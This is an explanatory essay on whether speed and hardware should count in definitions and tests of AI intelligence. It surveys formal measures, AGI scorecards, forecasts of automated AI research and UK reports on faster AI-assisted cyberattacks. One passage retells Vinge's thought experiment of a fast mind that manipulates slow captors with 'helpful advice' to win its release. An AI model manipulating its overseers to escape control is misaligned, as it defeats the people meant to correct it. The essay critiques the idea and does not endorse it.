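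The formula does reward learning in fewer turns. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a turn with one that spends 80 turns exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns, the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns, the second leads by 936 to 900. A faster chip would get both agents to turn 1,000 sooner without changing either total.

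### "Superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, "including time", to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter call adding such limits to a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they used so much computing power.

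They add that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The example is persuasive about brain size, but a rat that needed a year to solve each problem would be a better test of whether time matters.

The first half of their argument is weaker. A definition can leave out limited resources if the limits already lower an agent's performance, as they do for a driver who brakes too late. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so slowness doesn't lower the agent's score. Adding a time limit would change some agents' scores, so it can't be superfluous.

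Under Legg and Hutter's definition, more memory can raise a system's score by holding a larger table of stored answers, but a faster processor can't raise it. They accept that a giant table of this kind, like Block's conversation machine, would be intelligent if it performed well in enough environments, and they say they don't care if it is "absurdly inefficient".

They describe finding algorithms that get the most intelligence from each unit of computing as a key goal of AI research, but they want to measure this efficiency separately, as Burnell and colleagues later proposed for speed.

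### Adding a clock

A test has to end at some point, even if the definition of intelligence behind it allows infinitely many turns. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to design a test for any person, animal or machine, from very slow to very fast. The examiner could stop it at any time and get an approximate score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran. The paper describes four versions of the test, two of which take the examinee's time into account.

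Hernández-Orallo and Dowe first had to deal with slow environments, which could stall a test while the examinee waited. Even a very short program can take an enormous amount of time to produce its next output. They therefore measure an environment's complexity by adding the logarithm of its longest response time to the length of its program. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that responds within 1,024 steps has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30. If it needed about a million steps, its complexity would be 40, and the test would use it much less often.

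Measuring the examinee's speed is harder. Some of the advantage of acting quickly is legitimate. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a report in Spanish on early versions of the test, points out that an agent with more time can explore at random and then use what it has learned. A faster agent can do the same within a fixed period.

A fast agent can collect rewards without learning anything. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a random guess earns 0.5 on average. In one minute, a program that guesses a thousand times collects about 500 points, while a careful one that acts a hundred times and earns 0.9 each time collects only 90. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe noticed that a random agent's total keeps growing when all rewards are positive, and they want scores adjusted so that guessing has the same expected value in every environment. If the rewards are rescaled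 to run from −1 to 1, the guesser ends up near zero and the careful program collects 80.

This adjustment stops speed from earning points by itself, but speed can still make up for a lack of skill. A program that is only slightly better than chance, averaging 0.1 points per action over a thousand actions, would collect 100 points and beat the careful one. The examiner could use the average reward per action instead of the total, but *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2009) points out that an agent can deliberately change how long it takes. If only the average counts, an agent that wins its first three guesses by luck can stop there with a perfect score.

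An examinee may also respond slowly for reasons unrelated to its thinking. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could communicate only slowly and with special equipment. This would have severely hindered him in a conventional intelligence test, but a low score would not have meant he was unintelligent. A tester could similarly underestimate an AI system that has a slow network connection.

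According to *On the universality of cognitive tests*, the 2010 test adjusts the speed of interaction to the examinee's performance, and the result depends on how complex and how fast an environment the examinee can handle. If so, running the same program on a faster chip can raise its score, which is not the case with Legg and Hutter's formula. However, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded from a prototype's results that the test did not measure intelligence properly.

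*A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* accounts for speed more directly by letting the environment change at any step of the agent's computation. An agent that needs a million steps to choose an action may be responding to a situation that no longer exists. The time spent computing therefore affects the score without a separate penalty for slowness. This is close to Dennett's view that a mind has to keep up with events, and it has the same drawback, because slowing down the environment would make the same agent count as more intelligent.

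### Practice and power

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) measures learning efficiency by how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, after allowing for what it knew at the start and how different the new tasks are from its practice. If a chess player needs a thousand games to reach a certain standard and a program needs ten million, the program is the less efficient learner, even if the two then play equally well.

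Chollet wanted to prevent developers from getting a high score through unlimited practice. If a fast computer plays ten million games in an afternoon, his formula still counts all ten million as practice, so the chip's speed does not raise the score. He considered time and energy efficiency as measures researchers might also include, but left them out of the main definition.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) instead assigns intelligence to an algorithm and its hardware together. It replaces Legg and Hutter's infinite set of environments with a finite list of tasks, weights performance on each by difficulty, and adds up the results. The same algorithm on a slower chip completes fewer tasks in a given period, so it gets a lower score.

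Suppose a test has ten equally weighted tasks and a one-hour limit. A program that completes eight of them on a fast chip scores 0.8. On a slow chip it completes two and scores 0.2, although it would eventually have finished the other six. The slow system's measured intelligence therefore depends on the time limit, and with a long enough limit both systems would get the same score.

Perrier is mainly interested in energy, and he divides a system's power use by its intelligence to get watts per unit of intelligence. If the fast chip in the example uses 400 watts and the slow one uses 50, the fast system uses 500 watts per unit of intelligence and the slow one uses 250. The slow system is less intelligent but more energy-efficient.

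Perrier also derives a lower limit on the power that a given level of intelligence requires. The derivation starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Real machines use far more. In Perrier's formula, the limit falls if the hardware wastes less energy or if the algorithm gets more intelligence out of each operation that erases information. The formula thus seems to separate the contributions of the hardware and the program, but it assumes that intelligence can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of such operations. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally this approach applies. The multiple presumably also varies with the task, as the advantage of merge sort does.

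### Why isn't a calculator superhuman?

Companies and governments are more likely to use scorecards than these formulas. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the proposal that puts calculator software at the bottom of its scale, is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks. The first of its six principles is to judge capabilities, not processes. A system that can do the task doesn't have to think or understand as people do.

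They grade performance in the same way for narrow systems, which do one task or a few, and general ones:

| Level | Requirement | Narrow examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None given | Calculator software, compilers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
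| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold |

A calculator meets the table's requirements for the top level, because it beats every person at multiplying eight-digit numbers in ten seconds. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 without explaining why. The reason can't be that it follows fixed rules, because they count simple rule-based systems as AI, and their first principle is that evaluators should ignore how a system works.

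A careful person with no deadline can match the calculator, but Stockfish would still beat a world champion who had a day for each move. This difference explains why only Stockfish is at Level 5. But the defence is only partial, because a calculator that ties with the most careful people would still belong near Level 4.

Another defence is that people normally have calculators. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a comparison should have tools, and suggest that it depends on the real task. For example, they might judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety technology. But a chess player can own Stockfish just as an accountant can own a calculator, so allowing people their tools would also remove Stockfish from the top level.

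Morris and colleagues seem to decide whether something is AI before they grade it. This is consistent, but they give no test for making that decision. The omission does little harm to their main purpose, since a calculator is clearly not a general intelligence. They also describe their placement of the examples as approximate. The omission matters more to someone who uses the table to decide whether fast calculation is an AI capability, because Morris and colleagues would already have settled that question before grading.

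Once a system counts as AI, its speed can raise its level. By the Deep Blue team's rule of thumb, ten times as many chess chips would probably have moved Deep Blue from Exceptional to Superhuman without a better program.

Large-scale data processing can count too. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might have skills that no person has, such as analysing large volumes of data to make very good predictions or to work out what an animal's call means. They reason that a system that can do something people fundamentally can't do outperforms all of them by definition. Adding a billion numbers in a second also fits that description, but their examples are more demanding because nobody has written down a procedure for either.

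### Three points out of ten

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts speed as 10 percent of its AGI score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten equally weighted abilities. Speed is one of them, and is split into ten tests worth 1 percent each.

The tests include copying as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds, working out 9 × 10 × 11, choosing the larger of 5.11 and 5.9, saying "beep" on hearing the letter Q, and drawing circles with a computer mouse. A system earns the point for each kind of speed if it is at least as fast as an average well-educated adult. Time it spends reasoning before an easy answer counts against it.

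GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) each scored 3 out of 10 for speed, earning points for reading, writing and arithmetic but none for the other seven tests. Several of those seven involve images, sound or a mouse, and the two models either could not do these tasks or did them slowly. Speed was one of GPT-5's weaker areas.

The scoring also gives the same zero to a model that can't process images and to one that processes them too slowly. Faster chips could help only the second model.

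Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a test of reading speed that gives no extra credit for being much faster than a person. It times how long a model takes to begin answering a prompt of 100,000 tokens, which an average adult would need about five and a half hours to read. A model that starts answering after ten seconds gets one point, and so does one that starts after five hours. The score therefore measures whether a machine is fast enough to replace a person, but leaves out the enormous advantage in reading speed that Genewein and colleagues emphasise.

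Removing speed from the total changes little:

| Model | Full score | Score without speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 27 percent | 24 out of 90, or 27 percent |
| GPT-5 | 57 percent | 54 out of 90, or 60 percent |

GPT-5's overall score rises when speed is left out, because its 30 percent for speed is well below its average on the other abilities. GPT-4's score hardly changes, since 30 percent is close to its average. Both models are older now, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not publish scores for later models alongside their definition.

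Speed also affects other parts of the scorecard. Six points depend on producing ideas and words quickly and easily, one on searching a complicated picture quickly and accurately, and one on holding a spoken conversation without long delays. In total, up to 18 of the 100 points depend at least partly on speed. Scoring the program alone would require rewriting those tests as well as deleting the speed column.

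Hendrycks and colleagues include speed because they took their list of abilities from a leading theory of human abilities, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results. In people, speed tends to go with other abilities, but an engineer can change a machine's speed without changing its other abilities. Including speed also fits awkwardly with their aim of measuring the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". They exclude physical skills for that reason, yet moving a mouse quickly earns a point, and every speed score depends on the chip.

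The rule about reasoning time also means that a setting that raises one part of the score can lower another. Longer reasoning tends to improve a model's mathematics, but it often makes GPT-5 slow to answer. A fair total therefore has to come from a single setting. Hendrycks and colleagues used the one in which GPT-5 adjusts its reasoning time automatically.

How Hendrycks and colleagues combine their ten scores matters more than whether they include speed. A simple average lets a strength make up for any weakness. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that a system with a serious gap, such as having no long-term memory, isn't general however well it does elsewhere. He combines the same scores using a range of averages, from the ordinary one to some that a single low score pulls down sharply. On this measure, GPT-5 falls to 24 percent and GPT-4 to 7 percent. Hendrycks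 and colleagues also warn that their total can hide a crippling weakness, and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

### Speed as a separate result

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Their own framework gives a system a percentile for each of ten faculties, based on how many people in a large sample it outperforms, and does not combine the percentiles into a total. Evaluators would record speed separately for each faculty.

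Legg co-wrote both this framework and *Levels of AGI*. The framework calls response speed "a key performance metric", nineteen years after he and Hutter called resource limits superfluous or wrong. The two positions are compatible because both exclude speed from the definition of intelligence but still treat it as useful to know.

If evaluators reported speed as a separate result, they would also have to report the hardware and the load. An online model may answer more slowly at busy times of day, when more people share the same chips, so its speed percentile could fall between morning and evening while its other scores stayed the same.

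### Dollars, actions and hours

One widely used test that handles speed more practically is ARC Prize, a competition based on puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The organisers publish the cost of each task next to a system's accuracy.

Spending more on computing can raise a system's test score considerably. In December 2024 the organisers reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 percent of one set of puzzles on a limited budget, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. The gain of about 12 points came from letting the same model work longer. Price is still an imperfect measure of a program's efficiency, because it also falls when chips become cheaper or a company charges less.

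The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It uses small interactive games without instructions and compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need. Like the number of turns in Legg and Hutter's definition, the number of actions doesn't depend on chip speed. A system loses points for trying buttons at random, even if it can press a thousand of them a second. Thinking for an hour before each press doesn't add to its action count, although it may add to its costs.

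The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI systems can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on each task, then estimated the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. Horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months, and newer models have far longer ones.

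The 50 minutes are the time a person needs, which METR uses to measure a task's difficulty. A model that finishes such a task in two minutes has the same horizon as one that needs a week, so the figure doesn't directly measure the model's speed.

That works only if tasks take people a long time because they are difficult, not just because they are tedious. At the pace of Prony's workers, one person would need almost three years to add up a million numbers. Measured against that worker, an ordinary spreadsheet would have a longer horizon than any AI system of 2025. METR avoids most of this problem because its skilled workers use computers, and a programmer can add up a million numbers in a minute or two. The comparison then depends on the same rule about tools that Burnell and colleagues recommend.

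### One slow system on every scale

A system could be more accurate than the best human expert at every task but take a hundred times as long as an average adult. It would need about 17 minutes for a question that the adult answers in ten seconds, and almost two years for a week's work. A second system could run the same program on faster hardware and work at an average adult's pace.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, two systems that differ only in speed are equally intelligent. Chollet's measure also gives them the same score, since they learn from the same amount of practice. They have the same time horizon in METR's tests, provided the evaluators wait for the slower one to finish, and they take the same number of actions in ARC-AGI-3.

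The slow system does much worse on tests that take time into account. On Perrier's measure, if the twin completes a hundred equally weighted tasks in the period allowed, the slow system completes one and gets a hundredth of the twin's score. It would also lose points in an environment that keeps changing while it computes, and in the timed versions of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test.

Morris and colleagues would have to specify time limits before they could grade the slow system. It is superhuman at proving theorems if it has no deadline. But as a driver, it would take about 25 seconds to react to a child in the road, so it wouldn't reach the level of an unskilled person.

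A slow system that could outthink every expert would lose all ten points for speed on Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard, and perhaps the eight others that depend partly on speed, for a total between 82 and 90 percent. That is far above GPT-5 but short of the 100 percent that counts as AGI. If it scored zero for speed and full marks for everything else, Fourati's method would reduce its 90 percent to about 38, because of a fault that faster chips could fix.

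If the tests were untimed, Burnell and colleagues could rank an extremely slow system above everyone in their sample on all ten faculties, and they would report its slowness separately. People could then use the system for mathematics and would know not to use it for driving.

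## Is a human-level system that runs much faster superhuman?

Suppose a system is no more accurate than a competent adult at any task but works ten thousand times as fast. It would finish before the adult on any task the adult could eventually complete, but if both had unlimited time, it might score no higher.

Whether a much faster human-level system is superhuman depends partly on the deadline, as it does for a calculator. It also depends on what a mind can do with far more time to think, which is harder to work out.

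### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *speed superintelligence* as a system that can do everything a human mind can, but "much faster", by which he means several factors of ten. His simplest example is an emulation, a computer simulation of a brain in enough detail to think as the brain does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description of an emulation that runs ten thousand times as fast as a person and could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis is plausible, because four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of work.

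The outside world would seem almost frozen to the emulation. Bostrom imagines it watching a friend's teacup fall for several hours, though a fall of one metre would seem to last about 75 minutes. He expects fast minds to prefer digital work, because physical objects would seem to move so slowly. Messages would seem slow too. Light needs about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the world, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times as fast as a person's.

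Bostrom defines a *collective superintelligence* as many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation in many fields. He imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. He defines a *quality superintelligence* as one that is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, the way people are smarter than chimpanzees.

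*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares one person working ten times as fast with ten people working in parallel. Both can search ten rooms equally quickly, but the ten people can't finish a proof in a tenth of the time if each step depends on the one before. Computing has the same distinction between latency and throughput. Bostrom expects speed to help most with long chains of steps, and more minds to help most with jobs that divide into parts or need several points of view.

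Bostrom argues that quality is separate from speed and numbers. He says elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, yet they lack complex language and make few long-term plans. He thinks neither slowness nor small numbers can fully explain this, so human brains must have some useful structure that theirs lack.

Bostrom also argues that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. That may be true, but we can't infer much about what a system can do now from what it could eventually build. Otherwise, if people will one day build a superintelligence, they would already have its reach.

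Bostrom's earlier definition gave speed a different role. The scientific community knows more than any one person but takes months to reply, and in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he denied that it was a superintelligence, partly because nobody can have a conversation with it in real time.

### A thousand years as a dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that merely thinks fast "weak superhumanity". He doubted that speed alone would produce strong superhumanity, which he considered the most important kind. To explain the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

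Running a dog's mind faster presumably would not give it human insight. A dog can't do algebra, and more speed would only help it do sooner what it can already do. Vinge said in an aside that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. In that case, the new ability would come from the rewiring, and the speed would only make it show sooner.

The dog is a weaker analogy for a fast human mind, because people can use time to acquire abilities they lack. Someone who can't solve a differential equation may be able to after two years of study, which a mind ten thousand times as fast would finish in under two hours. People can also invent notation, write down what they can't remember, and build tools. Speed can supply a missing ability if the mind can reach it through steps it can already take. A system that couldn't learn from its own work would be more like the dog.

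An average adult who thinks much faster might still never match the best mathematician. Some insights may require holding more ideas in mind at once than that adult can, no matter how many years are available. And when the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even a millionfold increase in speed only slightly increases the size of problem that can be solved. Halfhill's claim that Deep Blue's programmers could have beaten Kasparov with 380 years for each move is plausible because chess has fixed rules and they knew how to check a line of play. It is much less obvious that a mediocre composer with 380 years could write music as good as Mozart's.

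Vinge thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to lead to release. The example makes a good case that ordinary intelligence is dangerous with a large enough speed advantage. But it leaves out how slowly the prisoner would learn whether a plan was working. If the captors took one minute to answer a question, the prisoner would wait almost two years for the answer. Vinge also expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed would be tens of thousands of years.

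### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

Forecasters have since built exact speeds into their definitions. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes how AI might take over the work of improving AI. Its first major milestone is the *superhuman coder*. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, require three things of it:

- It completes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
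- The company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers.
- All the copies together use no more than 5 percent of the company's computing budget.

The coding includes setting up experiments but not deciding which ones to run. Lifland and Jurkovic specify that the system must finish tasks 30 times as fast, not necessarily think or write 30 times as fast. An agent that writes a working program on the first try would finish sooner than an engineer who writes at the same speed but has to rewrite the program three times. The 30-fold figure therefore depends on the quality of the agent's code as well as the speed of its chip.

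Lifland and Jurkovic also estimated separately how long it would take to get from a system that works at human speed and cost to one that meets the 30-fold requirements. Their medians were 6.9 and 6 months, respectively, at the 2024 rate of progress. During those months, the system could already do the engineers' coding but would not yet count as superhuman. "Superhuman" here refers to the speed and number of systems working at the skill level of the best human engineer. The superhuman coder is therefore a mixture of Bostrom's first two kinds of superintelligence, limited to one field.

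In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) bring in quality at a later stage, when they distinguish a "superhuman AI researcher" from a "superintelligent AI researcher". The first does the whole job of the best human researcher, with the same 30-fold requirements for speed and number. The second is equally fast and numerous but vastly better at the job. They guess that the first would speed up improvements in AI software 25-fold and the second 250-fold, a tenfold difference that comes from quality alone. This difference is weakly supported, because it extrapolates from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Respondents gave a median answer of 6.25 when asked how many times faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one.

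Definitions of powerful AI differ on whether to include speed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a description of powerful AI as more skilled than the most capable people, running in millions of copies, and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The group behind *AI 2027* has moved away from requiring speed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, which has no speed requirement. According to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), a company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Speed still counts indirectly, since a company would be less willing to give up a fast system than a slow one.

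### When part of the work stays slow

The description that Redwood Research quotes warns that the response time of the physical world may hold a fast system back. A formula from computer engineering shows by how much. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. The formula now called *Amdahl's law* gives the speed-up of the whole job:

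speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 for coding and 10 for waiting for results. If AI does the coding 100 times as fast, the 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the whole project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times as fast. If coding took only 50 of the 100 days, the same speedup would cut the project to 50.5 days, which is only about twice as fast.

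| Share of the time that gets faster | Speed-up of the whole if that part is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if that part takes no time at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9 percent | 91 | 1,000 |

The last column shows why a faster chip eventually stops helping. Once coding takes 0.9 days, even an infinitely fast coder could save less than one more day.

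In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman (2025) used this argument against the scenario, in which progress eventually goes 2,000 times as fast as with human researchers alone. At that speed, the work that doesn't speed up can take at most 0.05 percent of the original time, or about four hours of a year-long project. Newman lists activities that people tend to forget, such as cleaning data, designing tests and checking safety. He supposes that AI research involves 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI doesn't help with ten of them, the research can go at most 100 times as fast.

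One commenter replied that Newman had overlooked how the milestones are defined. A superhuman AI researcher can by definition do the researcher's whole job, so it doesn't have to wait for humans to do any part of it. Newman largely accepted this. The reply is correct, but if ten activities are hard to automate, they will still delay the first system that meets the definition, and until it arrives they will limit the speed of systems that don't meet it.

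METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) estimates when AI research will be almost fully automated. If 99 percent automation meant that AI did the work that used to take 99 percent of the time, and did it 30 times as fast, research would go about 23 times as fast. This reading is rough, because the last 1 percent of tasks to be automated may take more than 1 percent of the time. The model also doesn't separate software engineering from *research taste*, the ability to choose experiments worth running.

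### Waiting for the computer

Even a system that does everything researchers do has to wait for its experiments. *When Decades Become Days*, an analysis of the scenario, explains that training models is expensive, so researchers constantly run into limits on how many ideas they can test. If an experiment occupies a company's chips for a week, a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast still waits a week for the result, which feels like seven months.

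Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine replacing everyone in an AI company with a digital copy who works 30 times as fast. Because the company has no more chips than before, each copy has only a thirtieth as much computing for each hour of its own working time. They estimate that this would cut the rate of progress to 22 percent of what it would otherwise be, so research would go about 7 times as fast as before (30 × 0.22).

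The 22 percent is little more than a guess. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that they would work at 60 percent of their current pace with a tenth of the computing. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent because they reasoned that research at leading companies depends more on computing, then extrapolated from a tenth of the computing to a thirtieth. If they had kept the 60 percent, the same kind of extrapolation would have given a speed-up of about 14 instead of 7.

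A survey asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a more extreme case, in which each person at the company would have 30 AI copies, all working 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, yet the respondents expected overall progress to be only 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. Five people can't settle the question, but they had seen how often factors other than labour delay research.

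However, Amdahl's law can underestimate the overall speedup because it assumes that the tasks stay the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect superhuman coders to do the coding about 100 times as fast and to speed up research about fivefold. With a fixed list of tasks, this would require coding to take up 81 percent of the original research time. But they based their estimate on how researchers would change their work if coding took almost no time. Researchers could check every experiment for bugs before running it, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and choose projects that need fewer chips. These changes would also shorten the work other than coding.

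Better judgement could shorten it further. The commenter who corrected Newman thought that much better research taste and flawless execution might make each experiment more than 100 times as useful. The limit on computing would then matter much less, but the gain would come from quality. A fast system with poor taste would only produce more bad ideas to test on the same chips. The value of speed also depends heavily on the field. The commenter contrasted this case with pure mathematics, where researchers need almost no experiments, so a thousand of the best mathematicians, copied many times and running a thousand times as fast, would probably make progress at least a thousand times as fast.

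These estimates are good enough to rule out the simplest inference, that a 30-fold faster researcher means 30-fold faster research, but not to choose between a 5-fold and a 25-fold speedup. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their guesses about each separate effect of a superhuman AI researcher, they got a 417-fold speedup, which they rejected because it felt too high. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

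### People with tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a fast AI system should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working without it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people today are already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors. Human brains have changed little, but people now have tools and accumulated knowledge, and AI is another tool. They predict that AI alone won't do meaningfully better than teams of people and AI at tasks such as forecasting and persuasion.

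They also warn that games give misleading intuitions about AI, because a speed advantage rarely matters outside such constrained settings. Forecasting illustrates their point. A system that thinks for the equivalent of a thousand years about next year's election still doesn't know what will happen during the campaign, because extra thought helps only as far as the available evidence allows. They also expect new technology to spread slowly. Factories took about 40 years to become more productive with electricity, because their owners had to redesign them around it, which took longer than replacing the steam engine.

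Vinge made a similar point about tools in 1993, when he wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

But the comparison with a team is informative only if the person contributes to the team. A commenter on Newman's essay observed that a person with a calculator is much better at arithmetic than a person alone, while a person with AlphaGo isn't better at Go than AlphaGo alone. The calculator's user supplies the problem, but AlphaGo's user can only repeat its moves or make worse ones, so comparing AlphaGo with the team amounts to comparing it with itself.

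When AI works much faster than a person, the person becomes the slow part of the team. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which goes to checking the result. Even if AI does the other nine hours' work instantly, the team can be at most ten times as fast while a person still does the checking. A company that wants to go faster has to let people check less, so they contribute less however good their judgement is.

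*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI can be unreliable and that organisations adopt it slowly, but argues that it may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. This argument is about the size of the change, so it is compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about speed. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires their essay, contrasts it with the view that AI will soon write the code for better AI, which will then do the same. That view is a more direct challenge, because an AI company can use its own inventions without waiting for anyone else to redesign a factory, although it would still have to wait for chips.

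Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that speed adds little when a system lacks information or someone's permission. They are less persuasive about contests, including some outside games, in which one side can act before the other responds.

### More attacks on old weaknesses

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The agency found that AI had made attackers faster and more persistent and let them work on a larger scale at lower cost. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency said the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

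Richard Horne, the agency's head, had given the same explanation three weeks earlier. He said the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a vastly greater scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency rather than their goals.

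Greater speed can increase harm without any new skill. Suppose a criminal group succeeds against one in every 200 organisations it attacks. If it attacks 200 a month, it has one victim a month. If it attacks 20,000 a month, it has 100. Even if working faster halved its success rate, it would still have 50.

Lower costs also make it worthwhile to attack organisations that were once too small to be targets. An attack that costs $500 in labour and brings in $100 on average loses money, but it becomes profitable if the cost falls to $5.

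Speed can matter even more when there is a race. If an organisation takes 14 days to install a security update, an attacker who needs 20 days to exploit the flaw is too late. An attacker ten times as fast needs only 2 days and has 12 days left to attack, so the flaw goes from posing no risk to posing a serious one. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest security updates.

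Horne said that AI was also helping defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. But Amdahl's law applies to defenders as well. If a company writes a fix in an hour and its customers take two weeks to test and install it, writing the fix in a minute would protect them only about an hour sooner.

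A definition of intelligence can reasonably leave out speed. Legg and Hutter's formula gives a program the same score whether it attacks one organisation a month or a thousand. But a risk assessment has to include speed, because the damage depends on how many attacks there are and whether they happen before defences are in place. Dennett's idea that speed matters relative to events is more useful for assessing risk than as a test for having a mind.

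The chips probably don't account for most of the extra speed, though. Attackers had fast computers long before 2026, and ordinary software could already repeat a fixed procedure thousands of times. They were presumably slowed by the work that needed a person's judgement, such as deciding what to do when something unexpected happened. A model that makes those decisions removes the slow part of the job, so the whole job can benefit from the speed the hardware already had. Even on the program-only view, that is a contribution from AI, although a competent person may have been able to make each decision.

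The agency's view of AI's skill has also changed since November. NCSC's December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), refers to capability itself in its title and says that progress in the leading models changes the risk for all organisations. The November finding described the tools that typical attackers were using that autumn, so it is weak evidence that the newest models add only speed.

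## Does the law treat fast computation as AI?

Under European Union law, fast computation alone doesn't make a program AI. The EU's AI Act defines an "AI system" without mentioning speed or how much data a system can handle. But another rule in the Act treats the amount of computation used to train a model as evidence of what the model can do. In the United States, patent judges have faced the related question of whether someone who uses a computer to do a familiar task faster has invented anything.

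### Why "infers" matters

Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after its release, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains the definition in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

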